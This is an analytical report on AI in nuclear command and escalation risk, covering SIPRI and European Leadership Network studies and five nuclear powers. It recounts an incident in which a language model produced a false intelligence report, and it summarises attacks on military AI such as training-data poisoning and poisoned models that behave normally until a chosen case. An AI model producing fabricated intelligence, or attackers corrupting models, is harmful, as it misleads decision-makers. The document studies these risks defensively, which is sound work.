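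The danger also varies with a country's nuclear posture. Russia and the United States can launch within minutes, so they would have little time to correct a mistaken assessment. Chernavskikh and Palayer place France, China and India in a safer group because those countries would take longer to launch. This grouping no longer fits China, whose posture now includes launching on early warning, and it may not fit India for long. Su and colleagues report arguments that India is building a similar capability by storing missiles in canisters, which allows crews to attach the warheads in advance.

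Who can order a launch matters too. In France, Russia and the United States the leader decides alone, while China may require a collective decision. Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest that several layers of human authorisation could catch errors. This would help most if the people used different information, because officials who all read the same machine-written summary could make the same mistake.

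Armed forces clearly want this kind of software. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, looking for AI in command, intelligence and targeting. The requests show what the military hoped to buy, but don't prove that anyone delivered it.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

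An incident in the spring of 2026 came close to the sequence Chernavskikh and Palayer feared. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated across the US military falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on unnamed sources.

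According to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce the report, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Officials found the error shortly before the planned operation, according to *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026). One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war", as quoted in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026).

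The software had no connection to nuclear weapons and launched nothing, but people began planning a military operation against a nuclear-armed state based on a false premise it supplied. This incident is better evidence for the decision-support argument than anything in the 2025 paper, which came out a year earlier.

It is much weaker evidence about nuclear war. Boarding a ship would have caused a serious crisis, but nuclear use would have required several further decisions. People also caught the mistake in time, and they had longer to do so than a warning officer would have if missiles appeared to be in the air.

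### When conventional weapons threaten the second strike

The other danger that Chernavskikh and Palayer describe can arise even when the software works correctly. A conventional attack on nuclear forces has to find, identify, reach and destroy the target. AI can help with the first three steps by searching surveillance data, recognising a launcher and guiding a weapon when jamming has cut its link to an operator.

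As these steps become easier, the threatened state has more reason to fear losing its ability to retaliate, a fear SIPRI's 2020 report described. Chernavskikh and Palayer add that the threatened state may widen the conditions under which it would use nuclear weapons, which makes its red lines less clear. The state with the better technology may become bolder and attack targets it would once have left alone.

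Chernavskikh and Palayer point out that a disarming strike would still require a great many weapons to destroy missile silos, air bases and submarines spread over a large area. They therefore expect large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term, and worry more about the smaller forces of India, North Korea and Pakistan. They also think concern about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up.

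A state can fear for its forces even when they are secure. Su and colleagues cite a May 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The report described AI and new sensors as a threat to American missile submarines and proposed road-mobile missiles as a remedy. But Chinese analysts fear that AI will expose mobile missiles. Each country seems worried about the type of force it already relies on, so pessimism about their own weapons may be driving part of the arms race.

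### India's missile strike near Rawalpindi

In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir, India and Pakistan fought for four days. India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at several Pakistani air bases. One was Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues use the strike as an example of AI affecting the nuclear balance.

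Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said on television that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React* (2025) reports his warning that a misunderstanding could have led to a nuclear launch. His government has an interest in presenting Indian strikes as reckless. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* treats the figure as unverified.

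A BrahMos flies at nearly three times the speed of sound, so it covers about 25 to 45 kilometres in the 30 to 45 seconds Sanaullah cited. One fired from 300 kilometres away would be in the air for more than five minutes. If Sanaullah was right, Pakistan recognised the missile only near the end of its flight, and the time available depended on Pakistan's sensors as well as on India's weapon.

The evidence that AI guided the missile is poor. Su and colleagues write that India's BrahMos missiles had AI-based guidance and target recognition. Their source is *Crisis by Confusion*, an essay for the Pakistani think tank CISS by Zahir Kazmi, a retired brigadier who advises the body that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Kazmi writes that such upgrades are "reportedly being explored" and, in his conclusion, refers to the missile's "AI-enhanced guidance", but he offers no evidence that India had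 installed it. He makes a more definite claim about defence, that India reportedly used Akashteer, an AI-enabled system for managing air defences, during the fighting.

Whether the BrahMos can carry a nuclear warhead is also in dispute. Kazmi argues that it can, because a compact warhead would fit within its payload of 200 to 300 kilograms and because India has assigned its nuclear weapons command at least 42 aircraft modified to carry the missile. Indian analysts maintain that the country's cruise missiles are non-nuclear, according to the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement*. SIPRI's yearbook chapter *World nuclear forces* calls the BrahMos that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in March 2022 a conventional missile.

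Escalation depends mostly on what Pakistani officers believe when they see a missile coming. The 2022 missile flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan, and Pakistan did not retaliate. But that was in peacetime, when a lone missile was more likely to be an accident than one heading for Rawalpindi during a war would be.

Su and colleagues think the short warning time gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use AI to speed up its response. Software might identify a BrahMos sooner and predict its target, but if the conventional and nuclear versions look the same on radar, faster analysis would not show which one had been launched.

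Deterrence held in the May 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan. In *Stability Under Pressure*, Akhtar (2026) warns against mistaking the crisis for a collapse of deterrence, but sees India testing the lower rungs of the escalation ladder on the assumption that Pakistan will absorb the punishment. That assumption could prove wrong in a later crisis, whether or not AI is involved.

### Ukrainian drones against Russian radars and bombers

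In late May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked Russian early-warning radar sites at Armavir and Orsk. Armavir's two radars are part of Russia's system for detecting nuclear missiles, and the attack on them seemed to be the first of its kind, according to The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* (2024). Liang (2024) reports in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* that the United States told Ukraine it was concerned. American officials feared that Russia would see the attacks as an attempt to weaken its nuclear deterrent.

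Russia had to guess why Ukraine attacked the radar, and the reason may have been conventional. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reported a suggestion that the Armavir radar could track Ukraine's US-supplied ATACMS missiles. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, was sceptical. In a post that appears in Charter97's *Ukraine Breaks Through Russia's Nuclear ‘Shield’* (2024), he noted that the radar could not detect anything below about 20 kilometres over Crimea, which is about 500 kilometres away, and that it might not share data with air defences. If he was right, Ukraine damaged part of Russia's nuclear warning system for little conventional gain.

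On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases in Operation Spider's Web, using small drones launched from lorries inside the country. The targets included Belaya, a base in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine that houses a regiment of Tu-22M3 bombers, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*.

Su and colleagues write that AI-guided drones that Ukraine deployed on a large scale caused the damage to Russian radars, warning aircraft and bombers. They cite a Kyiv Post article about the airfield attack, but that article cannot show how Ukraine guided the drones that hit the radars a year earlier. The claim about scale is also doubtful. The Institute for the Study of War concluded in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) that neither side had used AI drones at scale by early June 2025.

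The case for AI in the airfield attack is stronger but still circumstantial. Kyiv Post reported that Ukrainian military intelligence took hundreds of pictures of Soviet-era bombers at a museum in Poltava, which engineers could use to train drones to recognise the aircraft and their weak points. It cited videos of drones going for fuel tanks and missile pylons as support, although a skilled pilot would aim for the same places. Litnarovych's *Museum Bombers Reportedly Helped Ukraine Strike Russian Air Bases* attributes a similar story to Clash Report and presents it only as a report.

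Сизов credits the museum work to Ukraine's security service instead, and says the images "likely" served as training data. He also says operators steered the drones remotely through a camera and a mobile phone connection with a considerable delay. People therefore flew the drones at least part of the way, and AI may have helped with the final approach. A Ukrainian official later told AP (2026) that the country's aim was efficiency on the battlefield, not "100% autonomy".

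Whatever guided them, the drones allowed a country without nuclear weapons to damage the nuclear forces of one that has thousands. Russia revised its nuclear doctrine in November 2024, between the two attacks. The doctrine now lists uncrewed aircraft, alongside planes and missiles, among the "aerospace attacks" that could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 radar attacks may have contributed to the change, but so may other drone attacks on Russian territory. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons to the later, larger attack on its bombers. Russia's silos and submarines were untouched, which fits Chernavskikh and Palayer's view that a large arsenal can absorb such losses.

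### New risks or old ones

Chernavskikh and Palayer ask whether AI introduces new risks, worsens existing ones or fundamentally changes nuclear escalation. They call their paper a first step and leave the question open.

The two events from the October report mostly support the second answer, but only weakly. Pakistan would have had the same few seconds to react and the same doubt about the warhead if India's missile had used no AI. A drone strike can disable a radar whether a person or a program steers the drone. Speed, entanglement and cheap precision weapons explain most of the danger. AI could make such attacks easier and more frequent, but neither event shows how much difference it made.

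The Chinese ship example is better evidence of a new problem, although false intelligence itself is old. In the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers could compare the display with raw sensor data. A language model can accidentally produce large numbers of fluent, plausible reports containing claims that no sensor recorded, and a reader has to trace each statement back to its source to find the mistakes.

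AI models also give an adversary new targets. It could poison a model's training data, or extract sensitive information from the model and learn where important people and equipment are. It could also disable the system at a critical moment, and by then staff may have lost the skill to work without it.

There is little evidence yet that AI has changed how conflicts escalate. In all these cases, people chose the targets or planned the operation and decided how to respond. The clearest evidence of a change would be a crisis in which the two sides' systems reacted to each other too quickly for leaders to follow or stop them.

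### Could AI calm a crisis?

Chernavskikh and Palayer list better awareness and better-informed decisions among the benefits that armed forces hope to gain from AI, but they write far more about the risks. The possible benefits deserve more attention. Su and colleagues note that software that detects an attack sooner could give leaders more time.

AI gives leaders more time to think only if they use the minutes it saves and rivals do not take those minutes away. Suppose a missile will land ten minutes after a radar detects it, and officers need six minutes to assess the warning, which leaves the leader four minutes to decide. Software that halves the assessment time gives the leader seven. But if the rival then fields a missile that lands in seven minutes, the leader is back to four.

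Warning that comes months ahead could be more useful because it leaves time for diplomacy. Fortune (2024) reports that Rhombus Power, which claims to warn of North Korean missile launches, used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance with 80 per cent certainty. One correct forecast is little evidence of reliability without a record of the wrong ones, and this warning, though accurate, did not prevent the invasion.

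The same technology can also make accurate information harder to trust. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said in August 2026 that AI had sped up intelligence work enough to allow previously impossible missions. He also said adversaries with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). A leader who suspects every image may ignore a forged provocation but also dismiss real evidence that a rival is standing down.

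Even accurate and trusted information may not lead to restraint. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, describe a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, without further American troop deaths. Support for the strike was 31.6 per cent among those told it would kill 100,000 civilians, and still 27.6 per cent among those told it would kill 2 million.

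The researchers then showed participants both strikes side by side. Support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1 per cent, but the share choosing either nuclear strike rose to 40 per cent, mostly because the smaller one now looked moderate. A decision-support system that adds an extreme option to a leader's list could have the same effect, even if every figure on the list is correct. The participants were ordinary citizens rather than leaders with advisers, so the size of the effect in a real crisis is unknown.

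## The European Leadership Network on several new technologies acting together

SIPRI's studies examine one technology, AI, across different parts of the armed forces. In 2020 the European Leadership Network (ELN) began a project on how a leader would make decisions about nuclear weapons while AI, cyberattacks, space weapons, drones and other new systems were all in use at once. Officials call these emerging and disruptive technologies. The ELN argued that researchers had mostly studied them one at a time, and so had missed dangers that appear only when they interact.

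That criticism is partly fair. SIPRI's 2020 report covered AI in cyber operations, missile defence and conventional strikes, but it examined what AI adds to each of them and left out how a leader would cope with a cyberattack after losing the satellites that could have exposed it.

### Who did what

The ELN divided the project into four strands and worked with a partner on each. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reviewed 75 English-language publications, and the ELN planned a similar review of Russian and Chinese ones. The Oracle Partnership, a forecasting group, built scenarios for former decision-makers to work through. The Council on Strategic Risks studied methods for making complex decisions, and the Arms Control Association worked on policy.

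The Oracle Partnership searched patent databases and product announcements from the previous five years to choose technologies for the scenarios. It selected drones, space threats, cyber threats, deepfakes, AI and quantum technology. Patents are a poor measure of what will matter in a war because they show what inventors are working on.

The partners did not fully agree on the list. The Livermore researchers included hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre. Bianco and Paul (2024), in *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction*, left them out of the ELN's later work because many ballistic missiles are already that fast and experts dispute how much the new ones add. Bianco and Paul kept quantum technology, although the Livermore group reported that most experts did not expect useful quantum computers by 2030.

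### The 2022 assessment

Three of the Livermore researchers, Durkalec, Péczeli and Radzinsky (2022), produced the project's most systematic analysis, *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies*. They considered a conventional war between nuclear-armed rivals, which they regard as the most likely route to nuclear use, and focused on technology they expected to matter between 2025 and 2030.

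They identified five decisions that a leader might face as such a war got worse:

1. Whether to send a nuclear signal, for example by raising the alert level.
2. Whether to be the first to use nuclear weapons, in a limited attack.
3. How to respond if the rival does so.
4. Whether to widen the nuclear attacks.
5. Whether to start an all-out nuclear war.

For each decision, they considered how technology might change the leader's ability to understand the situation, deliberate and control the forces. They then considered how it might change the choice itself, by altering what the leader expects to gain, how far the war might escalate and whether the operation would work.

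Durkalec and colleagues expect some features of nuclear decisions to stay the same whatever technology a country adopts. A national leader has to order any use of nuclear weapons or delegate the authority to do so, though Russia's Perimetr may be a partial exception. The leader will consult others if there is time, and probably briefly even if there is almost none. Information will come from many sources, including sensors, intelligence agencies and commanders. The armed forces will rely partly on plans made in advance. Every nuclear power will want a secure second-strike capability.

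These features make it harder for one faulty machine to start a war, because people with other sources would still have to believe its false warning. Several failures at once would do the most damage if they left too little time for consultation or no working second source for comparison.

The assessment sorts the technologies into six groups and describes possible good and bad effects of each, mostly in combination with the others. It does not rank the technologies.

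| Technology | How it could help a leader | How it could make things worse |
|---|---|---|
| AI and data analysis | Sorts intelligence quickly and suggests options | Inspires too much trust, or gives contradictory advice |
| AI-enabled cyber operations | Networks find and repair their own weak points | An enemy corrupts information or cuts the leader off from the forces |
| Satellites and space weapons | More resilient warning and communications | Attacks on satellites blind the leader |
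| Autonomous systems | Commanders can quickly redirect surveillance | Swarms leave less time to decide |
| Hypersonic weapons | A non-nuclear strike may replace a nuclear one | Missiles evade detection and arrive sooner |
| Quantum technology | Secure communications and better navigation | Sensors may help an enemy find submarines |

The same combination of technologies can have opposite effects at different stages. Suppose a state has AI that locates targets, hypersonic missiles with low-yield nuclear warheads, and cyber and space weapons that disrupt enemy defences. Durkalec and colleagues think these weapons and AI might tempt its leader to strike early. But if the enemy used a nuclear weapon first, the same equipment might allow a small, precise response instead of a massive one.

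A combination of technologies may also stop working together during a war. Some cyber weapons work only once, satellites and drones get destroyed, and an AI adviser is of little use without its sensors. Leaders who have seen a tool fail early in the war may ignore it later, even when its output is correct.

Durkalec and colleagues based these conclusions on existing literature rather than new data. They assumed that nuclear powers are similar enough for one general account to cover them all. They don't expect technology alone to decide the outcome, because they think politics, strategy and emotion will often matter more.

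### A worst case for former officials

The ELN tested its ideas on people with experience of decisions about nuclear weapons at a Zoom workshop on 15 January 2021. Kubiak, Mishra and Stacey (2021), in *Nuclear weapons decision-making under technological complexity*, list nine decision-makers among the participants, including Curtis Scaparrotti, a former NATO supreme commander, and Franklin Miller, who had advised President George W. Bush. The organisers asked them to imagine advising the leader of a nuclear-armed Western democracy after an attack by a nuclear-armed autocracy.

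Kubiak and colleagues give an example of how events could then unfold:

1. **Satellites fail.** An unknown group causes a collision in orbit, which sets off others. Many countries lose satellites, but nobody knows who was responsible or how badly each rival has suffered. Forces go on alert.
2. **Drones replace them.** The armed forces launch untested drones to restore surveillance and communications, and prepare others to attack. Until the replacements are working, either side may believe that it has a brief advantage or is about to lose one.
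3. **AI sorts the data.** The drones send back more information than people can handle, so staff rely on AI to choose what leaders see.
4. **Malware corrupts the AI.** Leaders receive false information or none. Drones that have lost contact with their operators switch to full autonomy and may already be fighting each other.
5. **Deepfakes block the way out.** The leaders try to speak to their opponents but find several convincing versions of them on screen, all able to hold a rational conversation.

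By the last step, one side may believe it is already losing and retaliate against an attack that has not happened.

In these steps, each sensible repair creates the next weakness. Drones are a reasonable substitute for satellites, and AI is a reasonable way to handle the drones' data. But when the malware strikes, the staff no longer have the satellite picture that might have shown something was wrong. In the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, by contrast, officers could compare the display with raw data from sensors that still worked.

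The scenario is also unlikely because it depends on a chain of five steps. If each step had a one in five chance of following from the one before, the full chain would happen once in 3,125 attempts. Readers can miss this because each added detail makes a scenario more convincing, even though it also makes it less probable. The argument for studying combinations of technologies is stronger for short chains.

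### How three weaknesses multiply

One such chain needs only a cyber intrusion, an AI tool and a fast missile. *Technological complexity and risk reduction* (Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues, 2025) describes the first two links, in which an attacker gets into a warning network and plants data that leads the AI to mistake harmless activity for an attack. The third link is the short flight time of the rival's missiles, which leaves officers few minutes to check. This can happen even if the rival has not fired a missile, as long as officers believe the object on the screen could be one.

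The following figures are invented to show how the links interact. A false warning reaches the leader only if bad data gets in, the AI reports it as an attack and the officers miss the mistake. The chance of all three is found by multiplying the chance of each, given that the earlier ones have happened.

| Situation | Bad data gets in | AI reports an attack | Officers miss the error | False warning reaches the leader |
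|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 10% | 10% | 2 in 10,000 |
| Enemy hackers only | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10 in 10,000 |
| Less reliable AI only | 2% | 30% | 10% | 6 in 10,000 |
| Fast missiles only | 2% | 10% | 60% | 12 in 10,000 |
| All three | 10% | 30% | 60% | 180 in 10,000 |

A researcher who studied each change separately would find increases of 8, 4 and 10 in 10,000. Adding these to the starting point gives 24 in 10,000, but when all three changes happen together the figure is 180 in 10,000. It is higher because each safeguard had been making up for the weakness of the others.

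The links can also affect one another directly. Hackers who have studied the AI can plant the data it is most likely to misread. If that raised the middle figure from 30 to 90 per cent, the result would be 540 in 10,000. Automation bias, which does the most harm when time is short, would also tend to make the officers err when the AI does. The European Leadership Network describes a similar finding in a February 2026 report by Pogrebna and Paul, who concluded that human judgement and AI systems can interact in ways that increase risk.

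Because the probabilities multiply, a government can also make the whole chain much safer by fixing whichever link is easiest to fix. If a better AI tool recognised planted data and passed on only 1 per cent of it, the risk of a false warning would be 6 in 10,000, even with hackers and fast missiles still present. A false warning would also not necessarily lead to a launch.

The ELN's own publications differ on this point. Bianco and Paul write that the combined effects of these technologies "exceed the sum of their individual parts". Durkalec and colleagues claim only that the combined effects differ from the sum. Their claim is easier to defend because, although combinations can be worse than their parts suggest, one technology sometimes cancels out the danger of another.

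### Cyber weaknesses of military AI

The hackers in this example need a way to deceive the AI. *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (Saltini, 2024) groups the possible attacks by what they damage.

Attacks on integrity make a system produce wrong answers. An attacker can poison the training data or alter the finished system's inputs, for example by changing drone images so that it fails to detect a mobile missile launcher. Attacks on confidentiality reveal how a model works or what data it was trained on, which may help someone make it produce wrong answers later. Attacks on availability shut a system down. If the system manages supplies, troops may run short at a critical moment. Saltini notes that these attacks also threaten ordinary computers.

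She argues that attackers have the advantage because breaking such a system often takes less skill and money than building it. Defenders may have to accept worse performance to gain resilience, and fixing one weakness can make another worse.

Saltini sees several ways this could raise nuclear risk even if governments keep AI out of critical nuclear functions. Deception might cause surveillance software to pass false information into the nuclear command system. A state that fears being deceived might be tempted to strike first. Failures might also spread through closely linked conventional forces until a state felt so exposed that it considered a limited nuclear strike. This last route requires no false warning and resembles the link between conventional weakness and nuclear use in SIPRI's 2025 study.

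It is uncertain how easy these attacks would be in a real war. DARPA, the American military research agency, points out in *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) that most demonstrations have taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can see inside the AI. An enemy would rarely have either advantage. Saltini's claim that attacks need little expertise may therefore hold for simple systems on open networks, but it is less convincing for closed military ones.

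Specialists also disagree about how new the problem is. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that AI does not bring fundamentally new kinds of weakness to military systems, but that the weaknesses have different consequences once forces depend on AI. A contributor to the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* calls the weaknesses novel. Decoys deceived radars long before machine learning, but a poisoned model may behave normally for years before it meets the case the attacker had in mind, and its opacity makes the fault hard to find.

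### Can anyone test these claims?

An argument based on complexity is hard to refute. If new sensors can both calm leaders and tempt them to attack, any outcome will seem to fit the theory. Durkalec and colleagues acknowledge that every hypothesis they found about the disruptive effects of these technologies has a counter-hypothesis, and that no analysis can foresee all the interactions.

Nuclear crises have been too rare for history to be much help. Pogrebna and colleagues add that scholars disagree about which events count and how to compare them. Their brief wrongly attributes the 1983 false alarm to a misread radar; the alarm came from satellites. Unal and Cournoyer (2022), in *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making*, point out that governments already use models of complex systems in climate and health policy. But climate scientists can check their models against long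 temperature records, and nobody has a comparable record of nuclear decisions.

The participants in the 2021 workshop were experienced, and their worries can help a government decide what to examine first. Some thought that leaders were more likely to use nuclear weapons through a misunderstanding than in a planned strategic attack, and that this would probably happen during a conventional war. Some also thought that shorter-range nuclear weapons might be harder to protect from the effects of new technology.

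The workshop could not show how likely the scenario was, or whether the technologies were more dangerous together than apart. Participants discussed a single worst case, and no second group faced the same crisis without the new technologies. The ELN later wrote that the process had "validated" its assumption that complexity would create uncertainty and leave less time for decisions, but the designers had written both the uncertainty and the time pressure into the scenario. Eight of the nine listed decision-makers came from NATO countries and the other was Russian, so the discussion is also weak evidence of how leaders in China, India or Pakistan would react.

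Researchers could properly test parts of the argument by putting groups of officers in a simulated warning centre and giving them corrupted data, a faulty AI tool or a very short deadline, first separately and then together. They could count how often each group accepted a false alarm. If the combination produced no more errors than the separate results predicted, the ELN's stronger claim would fail for that task. The experiment would still reveal little about how a president would act if they believed that missiles were on their way.

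The ELN has since moved towards simulation. Between October 2024 and February 2025, it worked with the AI and Cyber Futures Institute to test an early prototype that used a "digital twin", a virtual model that people can keep updating with real data. The prototype covered cyberattacks, AI and deepfakes. Pogrebna and colleagues report that it helped experts explore how a crisis might escalate, but they give no error rates and acknowledge that such models cannot predict the future.

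Pogrebna and colleagues also propose replaying past crises with one factor changed, to see, for example, whether better intelligence would have altered the course of the Cuban missile crisis. The answer would depend on how the programmers thought Kennedy and Khrushchev would have reacted. The researchers recognise a more serious danger, which is that a government could build its worst suspicions about a rival into the model's assumptions and use the result to justify attacking first.

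## The European Leadership Network's study of five nuclear powers

In its research on complexity, the ELN assumed that nuclear powers are broadly alike, and almost all the former decision-makers at its 2021 workshop came from NATO countries. Its next project compared China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the five nuclear-weapon states (P5) that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. Alice Saltini, then the ELN's research coordinator, published the results in November 2023. She found that all five governments see a use for AI in warning and analysis and want a person to make the final decision on nuclear use. She also warned that they could adopt systems that nobody has shown to be reliable, for fear of falling behind.

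### Four reviews and two workshops

Most public writing on AI in nuclear command concerns the United States, so the ELN commissioned reviews of the literature in the other four countries. Fei Su and Jingdong Yuan of SIPRI covered China, Héloïse Fayet of the French think tank Ifri covered France, and Oleg Shakirov covered Russia. Saltini wrote the British review and relied on her own reading of public documents for the United States.

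The authors presented their reviews at a first workshop. A second workshop brought together analysts, scholars, defence practitioners and people from private companies, with experts from all five states. The participants worked through two tabletop exercises about a crisis in which one side believes its adversary has put AI into its nuclear command system or is using AI-enhanced tools. The discussions were confidential. Saltini reports no separate interviews and does not say how many people took part or how many came from each country.

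In the exercises, many participants chose traditional systems over AI for both data analysis and early warning. Leaders seemed more likely to accept AI's advice when it matched what they already believed. Younger participants were more willing to trust it, which Saltini thinks may reflect their familiarity with technology. The exercises therefore produced both distrust of AI and excessive trust in it, and without numbers it is impossible to tell which was more common.

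### Which uses each country discusses

Saltini sorted the literature by function and recorded whether official sources, outside experts or both saw a use for AI.

| Function | United States | United Kingdom | France | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Both | Experts | Both | Both | Experts |
| Intelligence and surveillance | Both | Both | Both | Experts | Experts |
| Decision support and command | Both | Both | Official | Both | Experts |
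| Targeting and delivery | Both | Both | Both | Both | Experts |
| Secure communications | Both | Experts | Official | Experts | Experts |

Most entries in the table record interest in a function rather than adoption of AI for it. The clearest exceptions are the Russian entries, in which experts describe AI as already in use for surveillance and some decision support. Some official entries are weak evidence of interest in AI for nuclear command. The table shows French official interest in all five functions, but in *French thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, Fayet (2023) found that no official document dealt directly with AI in nuclear command. The French entries must then come from statements about the armed forces in general. The official Chinese entry for early warning records only a desire for better warning, which China could pursue with or without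 AI.

### China

A 2017 Chinese government plan aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and lists command and decision-making among its priorities for military AI. By 2023, officials had said much less about AI and nuclear weapons. A 2021 position paper requires people to control "relevant weapon systems" and to be able to suspend them at any time. Su and Yuan (2023), in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, point out that the position paper does not specify whether this requirement covers nuclear command.

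Chinese experts and military officers were more forthcoming. One analysis lists three ways to combine AI with nuclear weapons: analysing intelligence and advising commanders, improving command systems, and building launchers that can operate more autonomously. According to another passage in the review, such launchers are technically achievable, and the obstacles are reliability, legal and moral opinion, and the military's trust in the system. In strategic command, however, Su and Yuan found a general consensus that AI should only assist and that people should make the final decision.

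The experts disagreed about how AI would affect strategic stability. Some feared that AI would help an advanced country find and destroy mobile missiles, leaving the weaker side unsure that it could retaliate. Others thought that AI could not fundamentally change whether American, Russian or Chinese weapons would survive an attack and get through missile defences. They expected AI to matter more in conventional war, at least for the foreseeable future.

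Chinese writers also described practical problems. They wrote that China depended heavily on American technology, and that software for judging threats had too little training data and had not been tested in combat. One writer proposed collecting training data from online war games played by the public.

Su and Yuan note that two Chinese military analysts based their list of nuclear uses of AI on a 2019 article by James Johnson, a British-based scholar whose work Saltini also cites. A use that appears in both British and Chinese literature may therefore come from one author and be weak evidence of Chinese plans.

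### France

French officials barely discuss the subject. According to Fayet, this is because France has few specialists, many people consider the technology immature, and the debate about nuclear deterrence is conservative. Most officials in the field treat AI as a distraction that would reduce the "purity" of deterrence. Fayet also describes two attitudes that discourage discussion. One is that AI in nuclear command is so dangerous that nobody should talk about it. The other is that nuclear command is so sensitive that AI will never enter it, so there is nothing to discuss.

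Official sources say that people will always have a role in nuclear decisions. Saltini reports that France worries less about its own use of AI than about other nuclear powers relying on it too much. French military writers have also identified a form of automation bias in which commanders gradually stop questioning an algorithm after seeing it succeed many times.

France may already use AI elsewhere in its nuclear programme. It has dismantled its test sites and certifies its warheads through mathematical modelling. Fayet thinks this work probably uses AI-enabled tools, although the documents she reviewed do not say so. A promise to keep a person in the loop for launch decisions would not cover the use of AI in warhead certification.

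### Russia

The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) describes two groups of Russian experts who write about AI and nuclear weapons and seldom overlap. One group writes in military journals about maintenance, early warning and command, and the other in international relations journals about arms control and stability. A diplomat who reads only the international relations journals could miss what engineers are proposing.

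In Saltini's table, experts say that AI already helps to guard stationary and mobile objects and patrol routes, and supports day-to-day and combat management. They also see a use for it in processing radar data, planning retaliation and, potentially, transmitting launch orders semi-automatically. Transmission would follow a leader's decision, so a government could automate it and still say that a person decides.

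Russian writers agree that people should remain central to decisions on nuclear use, but they also describe human control at an earlier stage. *Russian thinking on AI integration* quotes a passage in which radar and command posts detect a launch, and personnel then analyse the missile's parameters and decide whether the detection is valid. Petrov made this kind of judgement in 1983. A human check on the warning protects against different errors than a human decision to fire does, and a state could keep one while automating the other.

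Saltini considers Russia the least transparent of the five on human control. In *Russian military debates AI development and use*, Bendett (2023) describes keeping a human in the loop as the Russian defence ministry's guiding approach to research on AI and uncrewed systems. It is still unclear what this approach means for nuclear command.

### The United Kingdom

The British defence ministry published an AI strategy and a policy on responsible use in June 2022. In *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, Saltini (2023) reports that British documents require human political control of nuclear weapons at all times. Officials write little about how AI might be used in nuclear systems, although they see value in it for nuclear-related surveillance. They write more about the advantages of military AI than about its risks.

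Outside experts analyse the risks in more detail, but a small group dominates the discussion. Saltini lists the ELN among the active organisations, so she was partly reviewing her own employer's contribution. A House of Lords committee on autonomous weapons also discussed nuclear command with specialists in June 2023.

### The United States

The United States publishes the most, and its official sources discuss AI for all five functions in the table. Saltini found four main motives for further automation: giving leaders more time, improving early warning, sending orders faster and strengthening counterforce, which includes finding and tracking targets. Stronger counterforce could alarm a rival even if the other three changes made American decisions safer.

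American policy was also the most explicit in calling for a human in the loop in critical decisions on nuclear use, however far automation advanced. American openness makes comparison with the other countries harder, because a long list of American projects may reflect more publication as well as more activity.

### Can doctrine predict how states will use AI?

Because there was so little direct evidence, Saltini also reasoned from each country's nuclear doctrine. China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so she expected it to favour early warning, fast response and accurate delivery for a counterattack. The other four allow first use in some circumstances, and she expected them to want early warning and rapid decision support. Britain keeps at least one missile submarine on patrol, so secure communication with submarines is probably a priority. France might invest in systems that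 can keep working without AI.

The British and French predictions are specific enough to test. The broader comparison is less useful because states with opposite first-use policies want much the same things. If China bought faster warning software, it could be preparing to survive a first strike, to launch on warning or to abandon its no-first-use pledge. Saltini acknowledges that China's nuclear build-up makes its future priorities uncertain.

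Relations between armed forces and companies may be a better guide to the pace of adoption. China and the United States can draw on large commercial AI industries, though China integrates civilian and military research much more closely. The Russian state can keep funding military projects, but sanctions and the departure of skilled workers have hurt the country's commercial sector.

### What the five mean by a human in the loop

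Saltini infers from public sources that all five states reject complete automation of nuclear decisions. She found no shared definition of "human in the loop" and little debate about support systems that are not directly part of command and control.

The difference matters because a leader's decision depends on what happens before it. Suppose two governments promise that only a president can order a launch. In one country, officers see the raw sensor data and decide which warnings to pass on. In the other, software discards most warnings and summarizes the rest. Both governments keep their promise, but the second president decides using a summary that no person has checked.

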